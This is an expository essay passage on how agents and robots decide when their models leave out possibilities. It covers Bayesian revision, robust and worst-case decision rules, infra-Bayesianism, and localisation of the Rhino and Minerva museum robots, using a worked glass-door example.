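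The same could be true of doors. If the robot's prior of 0.5 came from a record showing that the door is open half the time, the 0.02 for "glass" should all come from "closed". The error is small here, since the odds of closed to open after six readings would be 9.0 to 1 instead of 9.4 to 1. It would be larger if more of the closed doors were glass.

Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version of the rule for discoveries that are irrelevant to the possibilities in question. A tenant who realises that the landlord might sell the flat has no reason to change the odds of noisy versus quiet neighbours. But somebody has to judge that the discovery is irrelevant, and once they have, the restricted rule follows almost by definition. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for which beliefs to hold fixed when people's awareness grows. Their counterexamples are convincing,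 so the defence has no equivalent of Bayes' rule for changing the model, and people have to decide case by case what a discovery implies.

### Programs that enlarge their own models

Designers of learning programs have to choose some rule anyway. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014), Halpern, Rong and Saxena extended the Markov decision process to agents that do not know all the states or actions. They found unknown states fairly easy to handle if the agent knows what actions it can take. An existing algorithm, RMAX, treats any action the agent has not yet tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward. This makes the agent try every action, and the agent adds new states to its model as it reaches them.

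Unknown actions are harder to handle. The agent gets a special "explore" action that may reveal a new action, and its success depends on how likely this is. If each search has the same 1% chance of finding a missing action, the agent will find it eventually. But suppose the chance on the nth search is 1/(n + 1)², giving 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Then the agent has an even chance of never finding the action. Halpern and his co-authors proved that if the chance of discovery falls fast enough, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, even if the agent knows how many actions there are to find.

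Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, describe their subject as completely untouched in reinforcement learning, which overlooks this earlier work. They do add a specific rule for what to expect from a new state. The agent gives it the average value of the states it already knows:

V(new state) = (1/n) × Σ V(s)

The sum runs over the n known states s, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent expects from there to the end of the episode. The agent then revises this estimate from experience.

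Zhu and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with an ideal agent that knew every state from the start. They prove that, with high probability and leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most:

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. When T is large, the bound grows with the square root of T. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on total regret is only about ten times as large, so the bound on average regret per episode falls to about a tenth. Methods that are given all the states in advance have bounds that grow at the same rate.

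This result is encouraging, but its assumptions are strong. The agent must return to its starting point after every episode. With high probability, no unknown state can be better than the average known one, which Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition. This makes the average an optimistic guess for an unknown state, which encourages the agent to investigate. Every action in every state must also have some minimum chance of leading to every other state. For a million episodes of ten steps each, and a guarantee that holds with probability 0.97, this minimum is about one in 2,200. For example, a robot that has just crashed into a glass door must have at least that chance of working normally again at the next step.

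### Suspecting that the model is incomplete

An agent that changes its model only when it meets something the model rules out may never change it. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents with causal beliefs about which variables affect which others. In one of their examples, a story about colonial India, a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. The governor's model leaves out the possibility that people will breed cobras for the money. They do, some of the snakes escape, and the number of cobras rises, which no version of the governor's model can explain. In their formal version, the governor then adopts the correct model and withdraws the bounty.

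Their other main example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each time, as the tribe's model predicts. Nobody ever skips the ritual, so nobody sees evidence against the model. A posterior predictive check would not reveal a problem either.

A third kind of agent never settles on one action. Suppose it can press a left or a right button, and believes that one pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, without knowing which is which. In fact both pay off half the time. While it presses the right button, the results look like the poorer button's, so it comes to believe the left one is better and switches. The same thing then happens on the left, and it keeps switching forever. No single result is impossible under the agent's beliefs, so none forces it to give them up. A posterior predictive check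 would help, because the long record of both buttons would look quite unlike data simulated from either hypothesis.

To represent an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete, Halpern and colleagues add two numbers. One is ξ(a), the agent's estimate of the chance that action a will lead to something it cannot explain. The other is v*, its best guess at the value of such a surprise. Leaving out how these estimates change over time, the value of an action becomes:

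V*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a)

V(a) is the action's value according to the agent's current beliefs. After three clear lidar readings, V is +0.86 for driving on. If a surprise would mean a collision, with a value of −100, then a 0.005 probability of surprise lowers the value of driving on to about +0.36, and the robot goes. A probability of 0.01 lowers it to about −0.15, and the robot waits.

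The second result is the same as when 1% of the robot's probability went to a catch-all that meant a collision, and it has the same difficulty. Halpern and colleagues leave both numbers to the agent's own judgement. An advantage of their formula is that the agent needs no likelihoods for the unknown, only a rough idea of how often it gets surprised and how much that hurts or helps.

### Going to look for what is missing

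People can collect data that might reveal surprises instead of waiting for them. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte (2022), in *Uncertainty*, recommend this for environmental decisions. They call cases with no useful models and often no data "knowledge uncertainty", and equate this with unknown unknowns. They advise starting with whatever is known, however trivial, and then repeatedly choosing the observation that should provide the most information.

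Their main example is the wild horses of Kosciuszko National Park in Australia, where one of them helped to develop the management plan. A 2020 survey estimated that the park had between 9,000 and 22,000 horses. Nobody has an established model of how much damage a given number of horses does, and deer and other invasive species damage the park too. But people broadly agree that about 350 horses a year can find homes elsewhere. A herd of about 3,000 produces roughly 350 foals a year, so this is the largest herd that rehoming alone can keep from growing. The plan also provides for continuous drone counts and software to detect damage in the drones' images.

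The figure of 3,000 is useful because it doesn't depend on the missing model of damage, but that also means it isn't an estimate of how many horses the park can bear.

Cripps and Durrant-Whyte give a formula for choosing the next observation and illustrate it with the search for hot granite deep underground. For each place a team could drill, they calculate how much the result is expected to change current beliefs about where the granite is. The team then drills where this expected gain in information is largest.

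The expected gain is an average over the results the current model predicts, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. After three clear lidar readings, the robot has only 0.015 bits of uncertainty left about the door. No further observation can have an expected gain greater than that, so a sonar reading looks almost useless, even though it is the reading the robot needs.

The formula does better if the robot uses it from the start. At odds of 1 to 1, a lidar reading has an expected gain of about 0.53 bits and a sonar reading about 0.71, because the sonar makes fewer errors. The robot would try the sonar first, detect an echo and wait. This is luck, because the sonar scores higher only for its accuracy with ordinary doors. If the sonar had been less accurate than the lidar, the robot would have chosen the lidar and missed the glass.

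Cripps and Durrant-Whyte acknowledge that comparing models is of little use if all of them are wildly inaccurate. Their practical advice protects against unknown unknowns better than their formula does. A drone that photographs the whole park may record damage that no one thought to ask about, regardless of the expected gain in information.

### When the first surprise is fatal

Revision works best when surprises do little harm. Gelman and his colleagues lost some time when their first models of voting failed, and then fitted better ones. By the time the governor could withdraw the bounty, the number of snakes had already grown.

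The robot with only a lidar gets no such chance. After three clear readings, about 73% of the data sets simulated from its model also contain three clear readings, so a posterior predictive check finds nothing unusual. The collision is the first sign that the model is wrong. If the robot survives, or if other robots use the same model, an engineer can then add "glass" to the list and prevent the next crash, but the change comes too late to protect the first robot or anyone standing behind the glass.

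Some decisions allow no second attempt. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried spraying particles on the scale needed to counter climate change, and the side effects are mostly unknown. Steele and Stefánsson expect that a serious attempt would reveal effects that nobody can yet describe. By then the particles would already be in the air. But they argue that people can often tell when to expect such discoveries, for example when a technology is new or a situation is unusually complex, and can take this into account before they act.

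Sometimes the engineer can discover that the model is wrong earlier and with less damage. The robot could creep up to the doorway until its bumper touched the glass, and the engineer could then correct the model after only a scratch. Even under the original model, creeping is the better choice if the loss from the delay is less than about 0.14, the expected loss from a collision at odds of 729 to 1. If the loss from the delay is greater than that, the robot will creep only if its designers have allowed for the model being wrong.

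## Fourth position: acting so that a wrong model does less harm

Designers can allow for a wrong model without knowing what is wrong with it, by keeping the robot's beliefs as they are and changing the rule for acting on them. Maximising expected utility means trusting the model's probabilities completely. Other rules favour actions that would still turn out tolerably if the probabilities were mistaken. Designers who use these rules have to decide how badly wrong the model could be, but they don't have to list every program, guess a likelihood for "something else" or wait for a surprise.

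### The best worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald gave worst-case reasoning its modern form in 1945. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, extended it to reasoners who cannot settle on one probability distribution. Such a reasoner has a set of distributions, C, and scores each action by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

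Here E_P[u(a)] is the expected utility of action a under distribution P. The reasoner takes the action with the highest score, a rule known as maxmin expected utility. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and nobody knows more than that. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the reasoner picks the second machine.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from consistency conditions, much as Savage derived expected utility, but they weakened the independence condition. The usual version requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with any third option. They require this only when the third option has the same outcome in every state. The representation theorems therefore support expected utility only for people who accept the stronger condition.

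In the doorway example, suppose C contains every way of dividing the probability between "open" and "closed". The worst case for driving on is a certain collision, with a utility of −100, while waiting always has a utility of 0. The robot therefore waits, and the glass door does it no harm. The designers didn't have to anticipate glass doors, because hitting one is much like hitting an ordinary closed door, which was already on the list.

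The same robot will never go through an open door either. However many clear readings it takes, C still contains some distribution that makes "closed" nearly certain. A smaller set lets the robot move but removes the protection. Suppose C contains only priors for "open" between 0.1 and 0.9. After three clear readings, the most pessimistic prior gives odds of 81 to 1 and an expected utility of about −0.23 for driving on, so the robot waits. A fourth clear reading raises the odds to 729 to 1 and the expected utility to +0.86, and the robot drives into the glass. No choice of C avoids both problems, because a glass door and an open one give the same lidar readings.

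Worst-case reasoning can also increase the danger. Suppose the robot is blocking the only exit during a fire. Its model does not include fires, so waiting scores 0 whether the door is open or closed, and the robot stays where it is. A worst-case rule steers a reasoner away from actions that look dangerous in some listed state. This helps if the missing possibility makes those same actions dangerous, as glass does, but makes things worse if it makes the action that looked safe dangerous, as the fire does.

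### Charging for distance from the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a compromise between trusting a model and fearing everything. They borrowed it from control engineering, where designers want a machine to stay stable even if their equations are slightly off. The method imagines an opponent who can change the model's probabilities to make an action turn out badly, but who pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change:

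V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + (1/λ) × D(p ‖ q) }

Here q is the model's own distribution over outcomes, p is the opponent's altered one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. λ measures how much the decision-maker worries about the model. When λ is close to zero, the penalty for altering q is so large that the rule is practically the same as expected utility. When λ is very large, the penalty almost disappears and the rule approaches the worst case over the outcomes with positive probability under q.

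*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows that the opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(−λu), where u is the outcome's utility, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones.

After three clear readings, the probability of a collision in the robot's model is 1/730, or about 0.0014. With λ at 0.02, the opponent raises this to about 0.010. Driving on then has a value of about +0.55, including the penalty, so the robot goes. With λ at 0.05, the opponent raises the probability to about 0.18 and the value falls to about −2.85, so the robot waits. But one more clear reading brings the value back up to about +0.53.

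The opponent cannot add "glass" to the list, because multiplying a probability of zero by any number leaves it at zero, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty for giving weight to something that q rules out is infinite. The robot with λ at 0.05 is cautious because its model already includes collisions with ordinary closed doors. If the designers had assumed the door was always open, no value of λ would have made the robot stop.

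### Letting past performance set the level of concern

Somebody still has to choose λ. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, argues that it should depend on how well the listed models have explained the data so far. After t observations, Lanzani's rule sets:

λ = (1/c) × (1/t) × ln(L_any ÷ L_listed)

L_listed is the highest probability that any listed model gives the data. L_any is the highest probability that any distribution in a much broader class gives the data, and c is a positive constant. If a listed model fits about as well as the best distribution in the broader class, the ratio is close to 1 and λ is close to zero. The agent uses Bayes' rule to weigh the listed models, computes a penalised worst case under each, and averages the results.

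Lanzani illustrates the problem with a coin. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, winning 1 for a correct bet and losing 1 for a wrong one. Its models give heads a probability of 0.9 or 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. The model with 0.4 is closer to the truth in the Kullback–Leibler sense, so a Bayesian who maximises expected utility ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average, whereas staying out would lose nothing.

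Under Lanzani's rule, the agent stays worried because even the closer model fits poorly. The average log-likelihood ratio settles at about 0.081, the divergence between the truth and that model, so λ settles at 0.081/c. Under the closer model, a bet on tails has an expected utility of +0.2, but its penalised value falls below zero once λ exceeds about 0.41, so an agent with c below 0.2 stops betting.

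Lanzani proved more generally that, for a given decision problem that meets certain conditions, some value of c gives the agent two guarantees. Its long-run average payoff will be at least close to what it could have guaranteed itself whatever happened. If one of its models is correct or nearly correct, it will also do almost as well as if it had known the truth. In some problems, agents that consistently react more weakly or more strongly to a poor fit cannot have both guarantees. If a lenient agent with wrong models settles on one action, that action maximises expected utility under the models closest to the truth, as with the Bayesian and the coin. A very demanding agent ends up judging actions only by their worst case.

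Some agents that follow the rule never settle on one policy. In Lanzani's model of a central bank, the bank does not realise that an aggressive monetary policy makes inflation more variable. A cautious policy has the effects the bank expects, so it worries less and tries the aggressive one. The results then fit its model badly, and it returns to the cautious policy. A robot that followed this cycle could crash each time it became less cautious.

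Lanzani's measure of fit distinguishes between the two glass doors described earlier. The door with a steel frame gives clear readings only 60% of the time, which neither "open" nor "closed" can explain. Over many readings, its average log-likelihood ratio settles at about 0.31, so the robot keeps guarding against a wrong model. The plain glass door gives clear readings 90% of the time, exactly as "open" predicts. Its ratio shrinks towards zero, so the robot guards against a wrong model less and less as it collects more readings.

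The guarantees concern long-run averages, so they are of little use to a robot that breaks at the first door. Lanzani also assumes that every listed model gives some probability to anything that can happen. The robot's "open" hypothesis violates this assumption because it gives safe passage a probability of 1.

### How wrong can the model be?

Wald's approach starts from a worst case, but often nobody can say what the worst case is. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim devised info-gap theory for such situations. His paper *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* gives a general reason to expect cases like this. People change their behaviour when they learn something new, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow, so no model of society can foresee everything people will do.

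Info-gap theory begins with the model and a minimum acceptable result, r. The robustness of an action is the largest error in the model that would still leave the result acceptable:

robustness(a) = the largest h such that E_P[u(a)] ≥ r for every P within distance h of the model

The decision-maker chooses the action with the greatest robustness. This is a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a good enough result instead of the best one.

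Suppose the robot's owner will accept any expected utility of at least zero. Driving on meets this requirement if the probability of a collision is at most 1/101, so the model's figure of 1/730 can be too low by a factor of about seven. Waiting meets the requirement however wrong the model is, so the robot waits. Now suppose the owner needs deliveries made and requires at least +0.5. Waiting is certain to fall short, while driving on meets the requirement even if the model's figure is too low by a factor of about 3.6, so the robot drives on. Ben-Haim regards this dependence on the decision-maker's needs as a strength, and it is reasonable for a more urgent delivery to justify more risk.

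Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often the one more likely to succeed, even though the method uses no probabilities. In the simplest case, the result of keeping an existing technology is certain and the result of switching is not. If the existing technology is good enough, keeping it is sure to succeed. If it is not, switching can't be less likely to succeed. The argument is sound for this case, but it depends heavily on the assumption that one option has a certain result.

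Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that it is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule and examines only values near the model's estimate. He compares this to judging all of Australia by a small area around one lake. Ben-Haim replies that a decision that can tolerate a very large error deserves confidence far from the estimate, and that the analyst must judge how much error the decision should be able to tolerate.

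In the doorway example, that judgement is the whole difficulty. A factor of seven may seem a comfortable margin, but if there is a closed glass door, the true probability of a collision is 1, which is 730 times the model's figure. The engineer cannot learn from info-gap theory that errors of this size occur. But the theory is useful because engineers can discuss "could this estimate be wrong by a factor of seven?" more easily than "is the model complete?"

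### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, combines worst-case reasoning with learning. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the reasoner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions (a credal set), so it can describe some aspects of the world and leave the rest open. The reasoner has a prior over these hypotheses and judges each action by its worst case under each hypothesis.

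In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy describes an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow no rule that a computer could work out, so no computable hypothesis describes the sequence exactly. An infra-Bayesian can still learn that every second bit is 0 without making any claim about the rest. Filan asks why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answers that any such average makes definite predictions about the other bits, and those predictions may be wrong.

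*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how this can affect a decision. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Players can refuse to bet. Those who bet win $1.10 for a correct answer and lose $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that he has an even chance of being right, so he bets. Omega can foresee his answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. She judges betting by its worst case, which is a loss, so she refuses.

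In the doorway example, the designers could add a hypothesis that the lidar usually gives clear readings but the doorway might contain anything. Under this hypothesis, the worst result of driving on is a collision. If the hypothesis has a prior of 0.02, with 0.49 each for "open" and "closed", its probability after three clear readings is about 0.04 and driving on has a value of about −3.1. The robot therefore waits, and more clear readings will not change this because they fit the new hypothesis as well as "open". The designers could add this hypothesis without thinking of glass, as long as they doubted that a clear reading means a clear path. But the robot would also wait at every open door, and with a prior of 0.002 it would drive on whether the doorway was open or blocked by glass.

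The truth must still lie inside one of the sets, as Kosoy acknowledges. The formal results make this requirement precise. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose results are only partly specified, while an adversary fills in the rest. The agent's regret over T rounds is:

R_T = T × V* − E[total reward]

V* is the best average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against the adversary. This is an easier target than the best reward available in the actual world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a method that runs in reasonable time for one class of these problems, with regret that grows roughly with the square root of T. It also proves that several slightly broader classes are NP-hard, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no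 fast method exists. The agent in these results does not know which hypothesis is true, but it knows the full set of possible outcomes from the start.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind and tests it on a "trap bandit". One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better option also sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents each started with one.

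| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disasters that a very bad prior caused, but did no better than a Bayesian with a good prior. In the mostly safe setting, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian had. All the agents included the risky world among their possibilities from the start, so the experiment is evidence that worst-case rules protect against a wrong probability, but it does not show how well they work when a possibility is missing.

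### Simple rules in large worlds

Some critics doubt that any formal rule of this kind can help outside Savage's small worlds. Binmore complained that Bayesians apply Savage's theory far beyond those worlds. In *Ergodicity*, the economist Kay argues that a new set of axioms would also apply only to a limited range of small-world problems. Kay thinks it would be better to study how good decision-makers behave. Such people are wary, for example, of bets offered by others who may know more than they do, which is also how Ingrid avoids losing to Omega. But Kay admits that in large worlds people often can't tell good choices from bad ones even afterwards, which makes it hard to know whom to study.

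The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules often beat elaborate calculation when the future is uncertain, and the best-known evidence comes from investment. In the 1950s, Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance of average return and risk. The calculation requires the average return of every asset, how much each return varies and how each pair of returns moves together. That is 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50, all of which investors have to estimate from past prices. A simpler rule, known as 1/N, divides the money equally among the N assets and requires no estimates.

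DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of real data. The models included Markowitz's method and versions designed to cope with errors in the estimates. The test was out of sample, meaning that the researchers judged each portfolio on returns that had not gone into calculating it. They used three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe interest rate divided by the variability of returns;
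- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio;
- turnover, which is the amount of buying and selling the strategy requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three measures. Estimation errors more than offset the gains from optimising. Using figures based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

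Gigerenzer has used the longer figure to argue for simple rules, writing that investors would have to wait "about five hundred years!" Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes this passage and warns that the research behind it is less clear-cut than the story suggests. The research found that no model was consistently better than 1/N, which is a weaker result than 1/N always winning, and the 500-year figure applies only to the larger portfolio.

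The test is strong evidence against fitting hundreds of numbers to a short record, the same problem Dietterich saw in making a model too detailed. It is weaker evidence about unknown unknowns, because the optimising models failed through poor estimates of quantities that everyone had listed. Equal weighting does limit the damage if a single company unexpectedly collapses, since an investor with 50 equal holdings loses at most 2% of the portfolio. It offers no such protection if something unforeseen hits the whole market.

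Simplicity alone does not help at the doorway either. The simple rule "go after three clear readings" sends the robot into the glass. The rule "never enter a doorway without touching what is in front of you" is just as simple, but it prevents the crash because it relies on the bumper instead of the lidar.

### The case for staying with expected utility

Many Bayesians think that none of these rules is necessary. They think "uncertainty that nobody can measure" only describes the limits of a reasoner with too little time, memory or insight. Such a reasoner knows that some possibilities are missing from the list and can act accordingly. If most surprises would make an action turn out worse, the reasoner should lower the action's expected utility. If surprises could go either way, the reasoner can keep the same estimate but expect it to change, which is a good reason to gather information and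 avoid commitments that are hard to reverse. People who can't put a precise number on their beliefs still have to choose, because doing nothing is one of the options.

The robot's designers could follow this advice. Most things they might have overlooked in a doorway would make driving on worse, and few would make waiting worse. Reserving 1% of the probability for an unforeseen collision makes the robot wait, as it did with the catch-all. Unlike the strictest form of maxmin, this reasoning still lets the robot drive on if the delivery is important enough or the likely damage is small.

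A supporter of maxmin can answer that this assumes people ought to maximise expected utility, which is the point in dispute. A more practical objection is that nobody knows whether to reserve 1% or 0.5%, and at 0.5% the robot drives on. But the rival rules have the same problem, since the robot's decision also changed when λ went from 0.02 to 0.05, when the owner's minimum went from 0 to +0.5, and when the prior for the open-ended hypothesis fell from 0.02 to 0.002. The Bayesian's number has one advantage over λ, because people can compare it with a record of how often surprises have happened.

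Bayesians also object that worst-case rules are too cautious, and some supporters of these rules share the worry. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* warns that concentrating on bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. Ben-Haim accepts that a worst case may be useless if it covers everything the laws of science allow.

As before, a robot that maximises expected utility will creep up to the doorway if the delay reduces its utility by less than about 0.14, and the glass will only scratch it. The strict maxmin robot would refuse even to creep, because a scratch is worse than the 0 it gets for waiting. In this example, adding the option to creep does more good than changing the decision rule to maxmin.

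When no such option exists, the better rule depends on the building. As before, driving on is better than always waiting only if closed glass doors account for fewer than about one in 117 of the times the lidar gives three clear readings.

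## How much does a missing possibility harm a robot? Finding one's position in a crowded museum

Critics and defenders of probabilistic models mostly agree that designers leave things out, but they disagree about how much this matters once the model controls a real machine. The omissions might make the machine useless outside the laboratory, or a crude allowance for error, such as extra noise in the sensor model, might compensate for most of them.

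In the late 1990s, the robots Rhino and Minerva guided visitors around museums in Bonn and Washington. Their maps showed the walls and exhibits but not the visitors, who often surrounded the robots by the dozen.

### How a robot works out where it is

Localisation means finding a robot's position on a map from its sensor readings. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1999) describes the method that the museum robots used. It treats every possible position (two coordinates and a heading) as a hypothesis and gives each one a probability. An area 30 metres square, with cells 15 centimetres wide and headings 2 degrees apart, has 7.2 million hypotheses. The full set of probabilities is the robot's belief, written Bel.

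Two rules keep the belief up to date. When the wheels report a movement a, the software works out the probability of each position l from all the positions l′ where the robot might have started:

new Bel(l) = Σ P(l | a, l′) × Bel(l′)

This motion update shifts the belief along with the robot and also spreads it out, because wheels slip. When a sensor reading s arrives, the software applies Bayes' rule:

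new Bel(l) = α × P(s | l) × Bel(l)

Here α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot is somewhere in a ring-shaped corridor with ten positions a metre apart and doors at positions 2, 3 and 7. Its sensor reports a door with probability 0.9 beside a door and 0.1 elsewhere. At first, every position has probability 0.1. After the sensor reports a door, positions 2, 3 and 7 each have probability of about 0.26. The robot then moves forward exactly one metre, and the sensor reports a door again. Only a robot that moved from position 2 to position 3 would have been beside a door both times, so position 3 now has a probability of about 0.66.

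The sensor update assumes that only the robot's position systematically affects its readings. Roboticists call this the static world assumption. For it to hold, the map must include every object that the sensors can detect, and an error in one reading must not change the probability of an error in the next, for any given position.

### One visitor, many readings

Visitors break both parts of this assumption. They block the sensors without being on the map, and a visitor who blocks one laser pulse will usually block the next.

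The robot at the doorway would have the same trouble if the door were open and a visitor stopped in front of it. Each pulse would detect an obstacle and multiply the odds of a closed door by nine. After ten pulses, the odds would be about 3.5 billion to one. But all ten readings have the same cause, so together they provide little more evidence than one. The mistake is temporary, since ten clear readings after the visitor leaves would bring the odds back to their starting value.

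A museum robot faces a harder version of this problem because it keeps moving while visitors surround it. In the standard textbook *Probabilistic Robotics*, Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005) imagine people lining up so that they look like a wall. Each reading makes positions near a real wall more probable, until the robot assigns a probability of almost 1 to being beside one. Independent errors are extremely unlikely to produce the same readings.

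The designers knew about the visitors and could have had the robot estimate each person's position too. Fox and colleagues rejected this because the computation grows exponentially with the number of related quantities. They left the visitors out and looked for ways to limit the resulting errors with less computation.

### Four explanations for a reading

The cheapest allowance is a sensor model that expects some readings to disagree with the map. The version in *Probabilistic Robotics* mixes four explanations for a measured distance z:

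P(z | l) = w_hit × P_hit + w_short × P_short + w_max × P_max + w_rand × P_rand

The four weights add up to 1, and each part describes a different way for a reading to arise:

- P_hit covers a beam that reaches the object shown on the map. It is a bell curve centred on the expected distance.
- P_short covers an unexpected object in front of the expected one. It falls as the distance grows, because a nearer visitor hides those behind.
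- P_max covers a beam that detects nothing, so the sensor reports its maximum range. Lasers can do this with black objects or in bright sunlight.
- P_rand covers readings that nobody can explain, and spreads its probability evenly over the whole range.

The last part is a practical version of the catch-all hypothesis, applied to single readings.

Suppose a robot is at position A, where the map shows a wall 4 metres away, but a visitor is standing 1 metre away. At another position, B, the map shows a wall at 1 metre. If the model contained only the bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, one reading of 1 metre would favour B over A by a factor of about 10¹⁹⁵, which any earlier evidence for A would be unlikely to outweigh.

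NVIDIA's *AMCL Tuning*, a current guide to setting up localisation software, recommends weights of 0.5 for the expected reading, 0.4 for random noise and 0.05 for each of the other two. With those weights, a sensor range of 5 metres and a P_short that falls by about 10% per metre, the same reading favours B by a factor of only 23. That would barely change the position estimate of a robot that already had good evidence for A. But if the robot treats five readings of the same visitor as independent, together they favour B by a factor of about six million.

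Engineers can reduce this effect by giving neighbouring readings less weight, much as Grünwald and van Ommen did with their data. Thrun and colleagues recommend tuning the software on recorded data until it works, because "there will always remain unmodeled dependencies" however sophisticated the mathematics is.

### Rhino's experiments

Rhino's sensor model already allowed for unknown obstacles. It was an earlier version of the four-part model, and Fox and colleagues had fitted it to eleven million pairs of expected and measured distances. They found that it worked with an occasional passer-by but not with crowds that corrupted more than half the readings. Its allowance for visitors is an average, which is too small when the robot is surrounded.

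They therefore added filters that discard suspect readings before the sensor update. The entropy filter keeps a reading only if it makes the robot more certain of its position. The distance filter calculates the probability that a reading is shorter than the map predicts, averaged over the robot's current belief about its position, and discards the reading if that probability is above 0.99. It relies on the fact that a person in front of a wall can only shorten the measured distance.

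The researchers compared the methods on two recordings from the museum in Bonn. The first covers two hours and about 1,000 metres of travel while the museum was closed. The second covers 4.8 hours and 1,540 metres at peak visiting times, and more than half of its readings were corrupted for long stretches. The researchers counted the robot as lost when its estimated position was off by more than 45 centimetres for at least 20 seconds.

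A second experiment simulated what roboticists call the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone picks up a robot and puts it down elsewhere without giving it any data about the move. The researchers made 20 altered versions of each recording. In each version, they simulated turning the robot roughly halfway around and shifting it by up to about a metre at random moments.

| Test | No filter | Entropy filter | Distance filter |
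|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost, museum closed | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Time lost, museum crowded | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Time lost with kidnappings, closed | 10.2% | 45.6% | 6.8% |
| Time lost with kidnappings, crowded | 39.5% | 72.8% | 7.8% |
| Average time to recover, crowded | 269 seconds | 1,310 seconds | 235 seconds |

Without a filter, Rhino would have been lost for about 77 minutes of the 4.8 busy hours. With either filter, it would have been lost for three or four minutes. This is strong evidence that a simple filter can compensate for a very large omission. The researchers had no independent record of Rhino's path, so they averaged the estimates from repeated runs of the methods and checked the result by eye. That may have favoured the filters slightly, but it can hardly explain such a large difference.

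The entropy filter was the best method in the crowded museum but by far the worst in the kidnapping tests, in which somebody moved the robot. It accepts readings that agree with the current belief, so when that belief is wrong, it discards the evidence that could correct it. The distance filter did well in both cases because it still accepts readings that are longer than expected, and a lost robot gets many of those.

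The robots also performed well in the museums. Rhino used the entropy filter and travelled more than 18 kilometres in six days, with one collision caused by its localisation software. Minerva used the distance filter and operated reliably for 13 days, covering 44 kilometres.

Rhino's one software-related collision was with an obstacle that its sensors could not detect. The museums contained many of these, including glass cases, metal bars and staircases. The designers had put them on a map, and the robot avoided them by keeping track of its own position. The collision happened because Rhino's estimate of its position was wrong by slightly more than the 30-centimetre safety margin. The robots could avoid the glass only because somebody had mapped it, and no filter would have protected them from a glass case missing from the map.

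Leaving things out of a map can even be useful. Fox and colleagues gave a robot an outline of their department building that showed only the walls, and the distance filter filtered out the desks, chairs and doors. Thrun and colleagues report that removing clutter from a map can greatly reduce the computation needed for localisation. This supports Dietterich's point that a more complete model is not always better.

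### Random guesses for a kidnapped robot

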